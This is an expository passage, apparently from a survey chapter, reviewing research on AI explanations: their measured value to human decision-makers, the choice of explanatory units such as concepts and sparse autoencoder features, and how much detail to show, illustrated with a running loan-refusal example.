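Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used models about as accurate as the participants, so that people could not gain much by simply deferring to the model. The study had 1,626 participants, with around 100 in each condition, and three tasks. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, helped by a model that was right on 84% of the examples. The third used logic questions from the US law school admission test. In each task, the comparison group for explanations saw the model's answer and its confidence. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted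 the words behind the answer.

Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers, adding evidence for the second answer only when the model was unsure, and having a person choose the highlights. None of these did significantly better than showing only the model's confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

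In the reanalysis of the two review tasks, the behavioral values range from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beer. One reason, according to the human-complementary calculation, is that the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people's own decisions had not already captured, except for highlights of the preferred answer on book reviews. In the hotel task, by contrast, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was far more to gain.

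Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the failure on the sentiment tasks. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and two experiments are little evidence. The comparison groups also differed, which may explain part of the contrast between the experiments. The sentiment participants already had the model's confidence, which bears directly on whether its answer is right, while the hotel participants had only the answer.

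### How many internal features an auditor needs

The third demonstration applies the method to the number of units in an explanation. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on non-toxic ones. For each test case, an auditor saw a prompt, the model's continuation, and between one and five sparse autoencoder features, each with a short description. The auditor then had to decide whether the model had learned from toxic data. Human teams have done audits with such features, but the auditor here was a language model, Qwen3-14B.

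For an ideal reasoner, the features' value rose up to the third feature and then levelled off, with only about 4% of the theoretic value still missing. One or two features did not improve the simulated auditor's accuracy, but three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04.

A designer who looked only at the theoretic value would stop at three features and lose half the benefit this auditor got from five. An imperfect user can benefit from features that are redundant in theory, perhaps because a second description of the same pattern makes it easier to recognise. Guo and colleagues draw a different but compatible lesson, that the auditor was extracting too little and might need training.

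The result doesn't show how many features a person should see. Unlike a language model, a human auditor can get tired of reading, and might do worse with five descriptions than with three. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because only the instructions that came with features told the language model to act as a security analyst. This probably mattered little, since those instructions produced no gain when they came with only one feature.

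### Building an explanation around what people miss

The human-complementary value can also help a designer choose what to show. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to divide up how much the prediction could improve on people's own guesses. The adapted method identifies the inputs that give the model information people have missed.

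In the researchers' experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's help. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, its year of remodelling and its quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six facts and another used only the four that people understood. The two models were about equally accurate because the researchers had added noise to the six-fact model.

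With the better-informed model, ordinary SHAP values cut people's average percentage error by 5.88 points, compared with 5.96 points for the prediction alone. Highlighting the inputs that people had missed cut the error by 6.94 points. With the other model, which had less to add, highlighting cut the error by only 5.31 points, below that model's average of 5.96 across all the displays. Highlighting therefore helped when the model had information that people lacked, but may have distracted them otherwise. The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

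An analysis of existing data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes found a gap, which nobody had deliberately created, between the information available and the information people used. People's own decisions contained about 15% of the information available for the task, and the model's predictions contained about 65%. When people saw those predictions, their final decisions still contained only about 30%. People had underused flickering faces as one cue, which suggests that an explanation for this task should point out the flicker.

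### What the calculation needs and what it leaves out

The method needs cases whose true answer is known. These are easy to find for hotel reviews but hard to find for loans, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Records of accepted applicants can't simply substitute for the missing ones, since the lender accepted those applicants because they looked safer.

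The method also needs enough data. Every hotel review is different, so an ideal reasoner that had seen each one once would remember the right answer and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the reasoner does about as well on cases it has not seen. But they point out that the ceiling then applies only to people who see the grouped version. Participants in the two reanalysed experiments read the original reviews and could in principle have beaten the ceilings, which are therefore estimates.

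Someone must also choose how to score decisions, and the estimate depends on that choice. Hullman argued in *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) that many experiments define the task too loosely to be informative, and that some score participants by a rule they never saw. When the right score is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a user might switch actions. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is more informative whatever the decision. The full loan report passes this test against both coarse reports, but neither coarse report passes it against the other, so a lender can't choose between those two without deciding what a default costs.

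The harder objection is that some explanations are valuable for reasons the score omits. A reader of Hullman's blog imagined a loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer approves the loan out of a sense of justice. If the score counts only repayment, the explanation made the decision worse, although many people would say it worked as it should. Another reader observed that a radiologist who answers for mistakes may refuse to use a more accurate model without some way to review its reasoning.

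Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem itself may be wrong. A designer can partly extend the framework to these cases by treating "contest the decision" as an action and scoring whether the challenge succeeds. An explanation that teaches an officer to spot risky applications may also improve hundreds of later decisions, but a score for today's decision excludes those unless the designer adds them. A lender should therefore not drop an explanation of a refusal just because it fails to improve the officer's accuracy.

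### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simpler test that needs no probabilities. They argue that an explanation improves a decision made with a model's advice only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. A later meta-analysis found that teams of people and models do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Fok and Weld do not apply their claim to debugging or auditing.

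An explanation can help a person decide whether a maze has a way through. If a model says that it does and draws the path, the person can check the answer by following the path with a finger, whereas finding a path may take a long time. The person can therefore accept the model's correct answers quickly and spend effort only on the mazes where it fails, even if the model is less accurate than the person. However, a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, so this check can only confirm that there is a way through.

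How much an explanation can improve a decision depends on more than its form. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible. A model's reasons for a wrong answer often look sensible, and it may give a bad reason for a correct answer.

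Fok and Weld collected 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three more the team did do better, but it did equally well without explanations. Two of those three come from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote. Explanations clearly contributed in the remaining five, which Fok and Weld judged to be the only five where people could verify the answer. However, they made that judgement after the results were published. The successful tasks, such as mazes and trivia, also have answers that already exist when the person decides. Many of the failures involved predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody can verify before deciding.

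Guo and colleagues reject the rule. In their view, verifiability coincides with usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true state, and an explanation can also help in combination with other things the person knows. Suppose a loan officer learns that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants. This doesn't verify any particular applicant's score, but it gives the officer a good reason to rely more on the financial accounts a self-employed applicant provides.

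Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Guo and colleagues count any gain in the expected score, while Fok and Weld count only cases where a person and a model together beat either one alone. The hotel experiment is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim. Its heatmaps raised accuracy by ten percentage points without letting anyone verify a verdict, but participants reached only 72.5% and would have done better by copying the model. The house-price experiment comes closer to refuting the claim, since the highlights helped even though people can't verify a price from a highlighted input. But its main results compare people with and without assistance, and don't show whether the assisted guesses beat the model's own.

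Fok and Weld also allow that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation can help by making it easier. This brings their view closer to that of Guo and colleagues, because partly verifying an answer amounts to changing the probability that it is right. For a task like the maze, a designer can apply Fok and Weld's rule directly and ask whether the explanation makes a wrong answer easy to catch. But a loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will repay in five years, so the lender has to estimate how much the explanation would improve the officer's decisions on average.

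## Choosing the units of an explanation

Even an explanation with valuable information fails if its user can't act on the units it is given in. The radiologist described by Orgad and colleagues needs clinical findings, but the explanation she gets is made of pixels. She can't look up a pixel in a patient's history, but she could compare "a lesion with an irregular edge" with last year's scan. A developer who learns only that two layers interact has a similar problem, because two layers can contain millions of numbers and the developer still doesn't know which of them to change.

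Each kind of data offers several possible units:

| Material | Unit | What a user can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel or region | Notice that the model relied on the wrong part of the picture | Leaves open what the model detected there |
| Images | Concept, such as "striped" | Compare the model's reasons with professional knowledge | Needs a word and labelled examples |
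| Text | Token (a word or part of one) | Spot a word that should not matter | Loses context, such as a "not" earlier in the sentence |
| Text | Sentence | Read the evidence in context | Hides which part of the sentence counted |
| Text | Claim | Check it against a source | Someone must extract it, and may misstate it |
| Tables | Raw record | Look it up and correct it | One decision may draw on hundreds |
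| Tables | Engineered feature, such as "late payments this year" | See a pattern across records | Hides the records behind it |
| Neural network | Neuron | Switch it off and watch what changes | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Neural network | Sparse autoencoder feature | Monitor or suppress one pattern | Its label may be wrong |
| Neural network | Circuit (connected parts that carry out a task) | Find where a fault arises | Needs a specialist to interpret it |

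Two ideas from the study of causation help in choosing the units of an explanation. The first is a way to check whether a unit is too broad or too narrow for the effect it explains, and the second is a way to check whether a coarse description is still true of the detailed system.

### Red or scarlet

In a 1992 example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too narrow, since any other shade of red would also have made her peck, and "coloured" is too broad, since a blue target would not have. He calls a cause proportional to its effect when it is neither too narrow nor too broad.

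Other philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, objected to calling the narrow claim false. Suppose a formula turns both 3 and 22 into 6. If the input was 3, it would be odd to deny that it caused the output just because 22 would have produced the same output. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, accepts the objection and distinguishes two faults. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured is false, since she will not peck at just any colour. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet is true but incomplete, and a claim can omit more or less.

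An explanation that is too broad or too specific can mislead a refused loan applicant who needs to clear any two of her debts to be approved. If the lender cites "your finances", she may build up her savings, which the model doesn't use. If it cites her two credit cards, she may pay those off when two other loans would have been cheaper to clear. Citing her "open debts" avoids both mistakes.

David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, call the choice of detail the "grain problem" and show two gaps in Woodward's answer. One gap is that his proportionality criterion penalises missing information but not redundant detail. For example, if a light has both an ordinary switch and a dial with ten positions, five of which turn it on, proportionality rates the switch and the dial equally because each gives full control of the light.

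The other gap concerns small differences. Suppose that one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the rest. Proportionality favours a description that separates the brands, because it captures more of what cancer depends on. But someone who wants to avoid cancer will not smoke any brand, so learning which one is worse would not help them. Kinney and Lombrozo conclude that the right grain depends on the decision. The same applied to the loan officer when distinguishing group A from group B made no difference.

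Woodward wants a criterion that doesn't depend on particular people's interests. In his reply he points to cases where a coarse description loses almost nothing, such as describing a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the positions and speeds of all its molecules. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, discusses this as conditional irrelevance, meaning that once you know the coarse facts, the fine ones make no further difference. A designer can apply the test by asking whether the lenders' names would change the score once the number of open debts is known. If they wouldn't, the explanation can drop them. For small but real differences, Kinney and Lombrozo's view seems the better guide, because an explanation of a model always has a particular user.

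Whether people naturally prefer proportional causes is less certain. Woodward knew of only one set of experiments on this question, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which found that proportionality strongly influenced people's judgements.

### When a coarse description is still correct

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description of a system matches a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers the theory as a foundation for finding understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a neural network. To test whether the two descriptions match, researchers change something in the detailed system and check whether the simple description predicts the result.

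Suppose the applicant has two credit cards and two other loans, and everything else about her adds up to 64 points. The lender's model subtracts two points for each debt, so she scores 56, four short of the cut-off. An explanation could merge cards and loans into a single unit, "open debts", at two points each. Now imagine a second model that subtracts three points for a card and one for a loan. It also gives her 56, and the merged explanation fits that score equally well. The two models come apart when she clears two debts:

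| Debts she clears | Prediction from "open debts" | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cards | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| One card and one loan | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both loans | 60 | 60 | 58 |

The merged unit is a correct abstraction for the first model because it always predicts the right score. It is too coarse for the second model, and an applicant who relied on it and paid off both loans would get another refusal.

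*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states the condition in general form. Translating the result of a detailed intervention into coarse terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and applying it to the coarse model:

τ(M_i) = M*_ω(i) for every intervention i,

where M is the detailed model, M* the coarse one, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. In the example, i might be "clear both loans", which ω translates into "reduce open debts from four to two".

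In a real network, researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the coarse description predicts. The share of swaps that match the prediction measures how good the abstraction is, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a share of 100% means the abstraction is exact. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that a search method published in 2023 made such tests practical for large language models.

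The share depends on what the description has to predict. For the second lending model, "open debts" predicts the score correctly in one of the three cases above but the decision correctly in two, because scores of 62 and 60 both lead to approval. The share also depends on which changes the tester tries. If most applicants pay off their cards first, the same explanation will look better than it does in the table.

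Causal abstraction can rule out a description that is false at its level of detail, but it can't show which of the true descriptions is useful. For example, a complete list of the network's numbers passes the test trivially, even though nobody could use it.

### What a new concept costs the reader

Neither proportionality nor causal abstraction accounts for the effort of reading an explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured that effort in six experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any question.

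The explanations were decision sets, or collections of if-then rules. One rule listed the foods that an alien would want when it was raining and the alien was grumpy. Three experiments used recipes for aliens and three used medicines for them, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning system. Participants had to predict what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check.

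In each setting, one experiment varied the length of the rules, another the number of newly defined concepts, and a third how often the same condition appeared. A concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. The explanation either gave it a name and a line of its own or left it written out inside each rule. The estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly were:

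| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, recipes | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming concepts separately instead of leaving them in the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Both effects of concepts were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one, which was recipes according to the paper's text but medicines according to its p-values. Repeated conditions had no significant effect in either setting. Accuracy did not clearly change with any of these factors, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations made them slower rather than less accurate.

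Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, but the concepts slowed people down. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group that used only the checking task, found that people seemed to prefer one complex line to several simple ones. Part of the delay comes from length, because each separate definition adds a line. But the explanations averaged three concepts, and three more lines should add only about three seconds. The rest may come from people moving back and forth between the definition and the rule.

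This result is a reason to avoid inventing concepts. A lender that creates a "financial resilience index" and defines it in a refusal letter gives the applicant something extra to learn, and "your income after monthly repayments" would probably be better. The result applies much less to concepts that readers already know. One definition in the 2018 study used "windy" to mean that an alien was checking the news or coughing, which nobody could have guessed, whereas "late payments" needs no definition. A loan officer who reads dozens of files a day might also learn a new concept once and save time on every later file. The study's participants saw a different alien in each question, so they had little chance to benefit this way.

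The task limits the findings in other ways too. Participants followed artificial rules that fully determined the answer, so they made no decisions of their own. Fewer than half of those recruited passed the screening, so the times describe people who could already do the task fairly well. Participants may also have hurried, since finishing sooner raised their hourly pay.

In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changing a fact than to predict the recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong. So a lender shouldn't assume that a refused applicant can work out from a set of rules what she needs to change.

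### Which features professionals could use

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A linear regression model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Many researchers consider this type of model easy to interpret, but this one has 461 inputs. The researchers built a tool that lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners used it for a total of 73 case analyses and called the list helpful in 91.8% of them.

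The units still confused users. The model took the child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no inputs, such as "child is less than 1 year old". The list could show a large contribution from an age band and almost none from age. A what-if screen let users change one of these inputs without the others, so they could describe a six-year-old who was also under one. The researchers merged the inputs into a single "age" and added up their contributions. The merged unit is easier to read and rules out changes that no real child could undergo.

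Screeners also disliked the wording of entries such as "child has siblings: false", so the researchers changed them to statements like "child does not have siblings". Rewording couldn't fix every problem, though. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score, and wrote, "I can't imagine [that] is protective." She understood the explanation well enough to question the model, but only a developer could have changed it. The study used synthetic data and did not measure the quality of decisions. It therefore shows what confused screeners, but not whether the new units helped them protect children.

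Readable features are not always coarser ones. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, compare that project with four others:

- Security analysts looking for infected computers found the raw network logs more useful than engineered features such as the number of failed requests, because their next step was to investigate the specific web domains that a computer had tried to reach.
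- Surgical clinicians found some features that summarised a patient's vital signs harder to interpret than the original signals.
- People who run online courses found abstract concepts such as "participation" most useful, but needed to know which records went into them.
- Satellite operators needed to see which values were real measurements and which the software had filled in.

These are accounts of the researchers' own projects, without controlled comparisons, but they suggest that an explanation should use the units the person will act on next. An analyst who investigates domains needs more detail than a count of failures, while a teacher who wants to re-engage a class doesn't need a record of every click. The model can keep its own inputs as long as software translates them for the reader. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a tool that did this for child welfare screening and wind turbine monitoring.

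### When people can't recognise the concepts

A concept with a familiar name may still be hard to find in a particular case. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed photographs to 125 people and asked all but one group to tick which concepts from a list were present. Each concept raised or lowered the scores of four possible scenes, such as a bedroom, and the scene with the highest total was the explanation's prediction of the model's output. The remaining group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

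| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers chose only pictures for which recognising the concepts perfectly would lead to the right answer. The explanations were therefore correct for these pictures, but people could not reliably recognise the concepts needed to apply them, which accounts for the entire gap between about 64% and 100%.

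Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that some methods use. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts, while predictions were about equally accurate at 8, 16 and 32. The limit is based largely on participants' preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and people who repair models might accept longer lists.

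The concepts can also be a poor fit for the model. The researchers trained simple detectors for the concepts, compared their performance with the model's performance on scenes, and found that the concepts were usually harder to learn. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All of these were harder to detect than a bathroom, so a model probably doesn't find a screen door first and then infer the room from it.

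The vocabulary also depends on which labelled pictures a researcher uses. For the same model, the explanation of "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection of pictures, and plaything and road with another. Of 123 neurons labelled with both collections, 60 got very different names, including one that was "pool table" with the first and "horse" with the second. Before showing these words to a user, a designer should test whether changing the concept changes the model's output.

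### Why no autoencoder size suits every task

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts prepared in advance, but they don't determine how fine the units should be. An engineer has to choose the size of the dictionary, which is the autoencoder's full set of features, before training begins.

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, a feature may split into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true basic units.

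Leask and colleagues tested this hope on two language models, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the smaller one. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the description of the network's activity improved. Many features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the dictionary of 768.

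Larger dictionaries have a different fault, because they may combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. Training rewards fewer active features, so a large dictionary may learn "blue square" and lose "blue" as a separate unit.

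To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original features.

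As the example of Sophie the pigeon shows, which dictionary is better depends on what the network responds to. If it responds to anything red, the six-feature dictionary has the proportional unit, while the larger one splits the cause into red circles, red squares and red triangles. The larger dictionary has the right unit if the network responds only to blue squares, because "blue" is then too broad.

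A split can also leave gaps in a feature that looks general. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes earlier work in which a feature for words starting with L could fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" had its own feature. Similarly, an auditor who monitors a "late payment" feature could miss late mortgage payments if the dictionary contains a separate feature for them. As the paper's title indicates, another autoencoder trained on the same data may split features differently, so the auditor can't assume it will have the same gaps.

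Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, but they don't offer a way to predict which size that will be, and they did not study the largest autoencoders. The choice of size is separate from the choice of how many features to display, which Guo and colleagues varied in their simulated audit.

Joshi and colleagues suggest how the requirements might differ between tasks. An engineer may be able to detect a concept using features that mix it with others, provided that some weighted combination of them separates cases where the concept is present from cases where it is absent. Steering the model's behaviour may require a group of features specific to the concept. Editing a single fact requires individual features that don't blend several things together. A dictionary good enough for warning an auditor about late payments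 may therefore be too coarse for a developer who wants to change how the model treats late payments.

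## Choosing how much to show, and in what order

Once the lender has chosen open debts, income and credit history as its units, it still has to decide how many of them to show the refused applicant, and whether to show them all at once. Common sense supports a short list, as does Miller's finding that people who explain things to each other pick one or two causes out of many. But someone reading a letter usually can't ask a follow-up question, as she could in a conversation. Experiments that varied the amount of detail have given conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

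### Two ways to shorten an explanation

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving parts out or by replacing them with something simpler. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish the two with terms from formal logic. Leaving parts out reduces an explanation's completeness, which is the extent to which it covers all of the system. Oversimplifying reduces its soundness, which is the extent to which each part is true of the system.

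The lending model in the earlier example subtracts three points for each credit card and one for each other loan. A letter that gives only the figure for cards is sound but incomplete. If the letter instead gives the correct figures for income and credit history but states that every debt subtracts two points, it covers all the inputs but is unsound. The unsound letter could lead to another refusal, just as the merged "open debts" unit could. With the incomplete letter, the applicant would probably pay off both cards and get her loan.

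The same choice arises with standard explanation methods. Listing only the three largest feature attributions reduces completeness. Explaining a large model through a few simple rules fitted to approximate it reduces soundness.

### When the fullest explanation worked best

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. The recommender found listeners with similar taste, took artists from their playlists, then picked songs using 100 decision trees, which are flow charts that sort songs by properties such as tempo and loudness. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it.

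The four groups saw different combinations of soundness and completeness:

| Soundness, completeness | Explanation of the song | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the model's certainty, a diagram of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium, medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the model's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
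| High, low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest scores |
| Low, high | A rule with one property that imitated the 100 | The same as the first group | Second-best average score, least trust |

The scores measured participants' mental models of how the recommender worked. Each score was the number of correct statements a person made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4.

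Only people with the fullest explanation correctly described how the system chose songs, although the researchers had expected that version to overwhelm people and the medium one to be the best compromise. The diagram of the whole process seems to have helped. People rarely consulted it, but half of those who did later described the choice of artists correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation. People showed almost no interest in the model's certainty, which only two mentioned, once each.

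Oversimplifying the explanation reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the one-property rule, and one of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. They correctly judged the rule unsound, but they also rated the explanation as incomplete, although it covered as much as the fullest one. Across the study, people's ratings of accuracy and coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. A designer who oversimplifies one part may therefore lose people's trust in the rest.

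Groups of four or five people are too small to show how large these differences are, and one unusually attentive participant could have changed a whole group's results. The study still shows that people without technical training can use a full explanation, and that a medium amount is not automatically a safe choice. These findings may not hold for people in a hurry, since the participants spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them questions. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest explanation, because someone who has seen a diagram of the process has more correct things to repeat.

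### When showing the model made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how much each feature added to the predicted price (a clear model), while others did not (a black box). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

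In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The paper mostly reports test statistics, but approximate effects can be calculated from these and the group sizes. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much participants typically differ from each other. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

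| Outcome | Comparison | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Clear two-feature model against the other three | 0.9 better in experiment 1, 1.0 better in experiment 2 |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Clear two-feature model against black-box eight-feature model | Under 0.1 in both, not significant |
| Correcting a badly overpriced apartment | Clear models against black boxes | 0.2 worse in experiment 1, 0.3 worse in experiment 2 |

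People who saw the small clear model could predict its output far better, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the small clear model than in the black box with eight features (an effect of 0.23). The difference shrank to 0.07 in the second experiment and was no longer significant.

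The overpriced apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and then subtracted $260,000, so it valued the 726-square-foot apartment at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model's price was too high because the model did not account for how few bedrooms the apartment had. All the groups with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model, but those who could see the calculation stayed closest to the model's price. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people's estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts whether they had a clear model or a black box.

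The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where participants priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model. Those who later saw a clear model corrected its error about as well as those who saw a black box. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, which dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and it was about 0.4 standard deviations on each of two odd apartments. Other participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, the gap between clear and black-box models disappeared for one apartment and fell to a non-significant 0.2 standard deviations for the other.

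Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which the numbers distract people from the apartment itself. This is plausible for the clear eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, it gave the worst results for predicting the model's output, following the model and pricing ordinary apartments, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. Overload is a less convincing explanation for the fourth experiment, which used only two-feature models, because two multiplications and a subtraction are not much to take in. Perhaps people who saw the arithmetic found the price better justified and stopped looking for problems. A message about the odd layout would help in either case, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

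### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues wanted people to understand a system well enough to correct it, so they asked people how it worked. The closest measure in the apartment experiments is how well people predicted the model's output, and seeing inside a small model helped with that a great deal. Seeing inside did harm when people had to notice that a particular case was odd. The two-feature rule uses only bathrooms and square footage, so someone can understand it perfectly and still overlook the single bedroom.

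The studies disagree about how much detail helps. The music listeners understood best with the fullest explanation, whereas the apartment participants found the clear model with eight features the hardest to predict. One possible reason is time, since the music listeners had a long session with a researcher and the apartment participants worked alone online. Another is the kind of detail, since a diagram of a process shows how its parts fit together, while six more numbers mostly add arithmetic. Neither study tested these possibilities.

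The music study is the better guide for a developer who has to repair a model, because a fault could be in any part the explanation leaves out. A loan officer's task is closer to pricing apartments. The officer needs to notice that this applicant's records are a month old, and a full list of the model's weights could make that harder.

### Showing detail in stages

A designer can show a summary first and give more detail in steps or on request, which is called progressive disclosure. Software designers have used it since the Xerox Star and early word processors to hide advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed it for explanations after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

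In the first study, 74 people tried two versions of the program. One displayed only a meter for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Beforehand, people expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate, but after using both they split evenly, with 37 preferring each. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload. Of those who preferred the plain meter, 24% thought that it took the context of their writing into account, although both versions used the same model, which was based only on individual words.

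The second study had 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button. Several students thought the program coloured too many words and wanted to see only the strongly emotional ones. Some objected that it treated "I" as slightly negative. Other research links frequent use of "I" to low mood, so there was a basis for this rating, but it looked like a mistake to the students. One student who had clicked the button to see the coloured words tried to click it again for further explanation.

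This led Springer and Whittaker to propose that the program first show the rating alone, then a sentence about how it calculated the rating, then the few words that mattered most, and then the rest. Further clicks could reveal how the developers collected the data or summarise the model. The researchers didn't test the full sequence. Another problem is that people liked the plain meter partly because it hid the model's mistakes. Hiding mistakes may be acceptable in a writing program, but a loan officer has to catch them, so any warning about missing or outdated data should appear at the first step.

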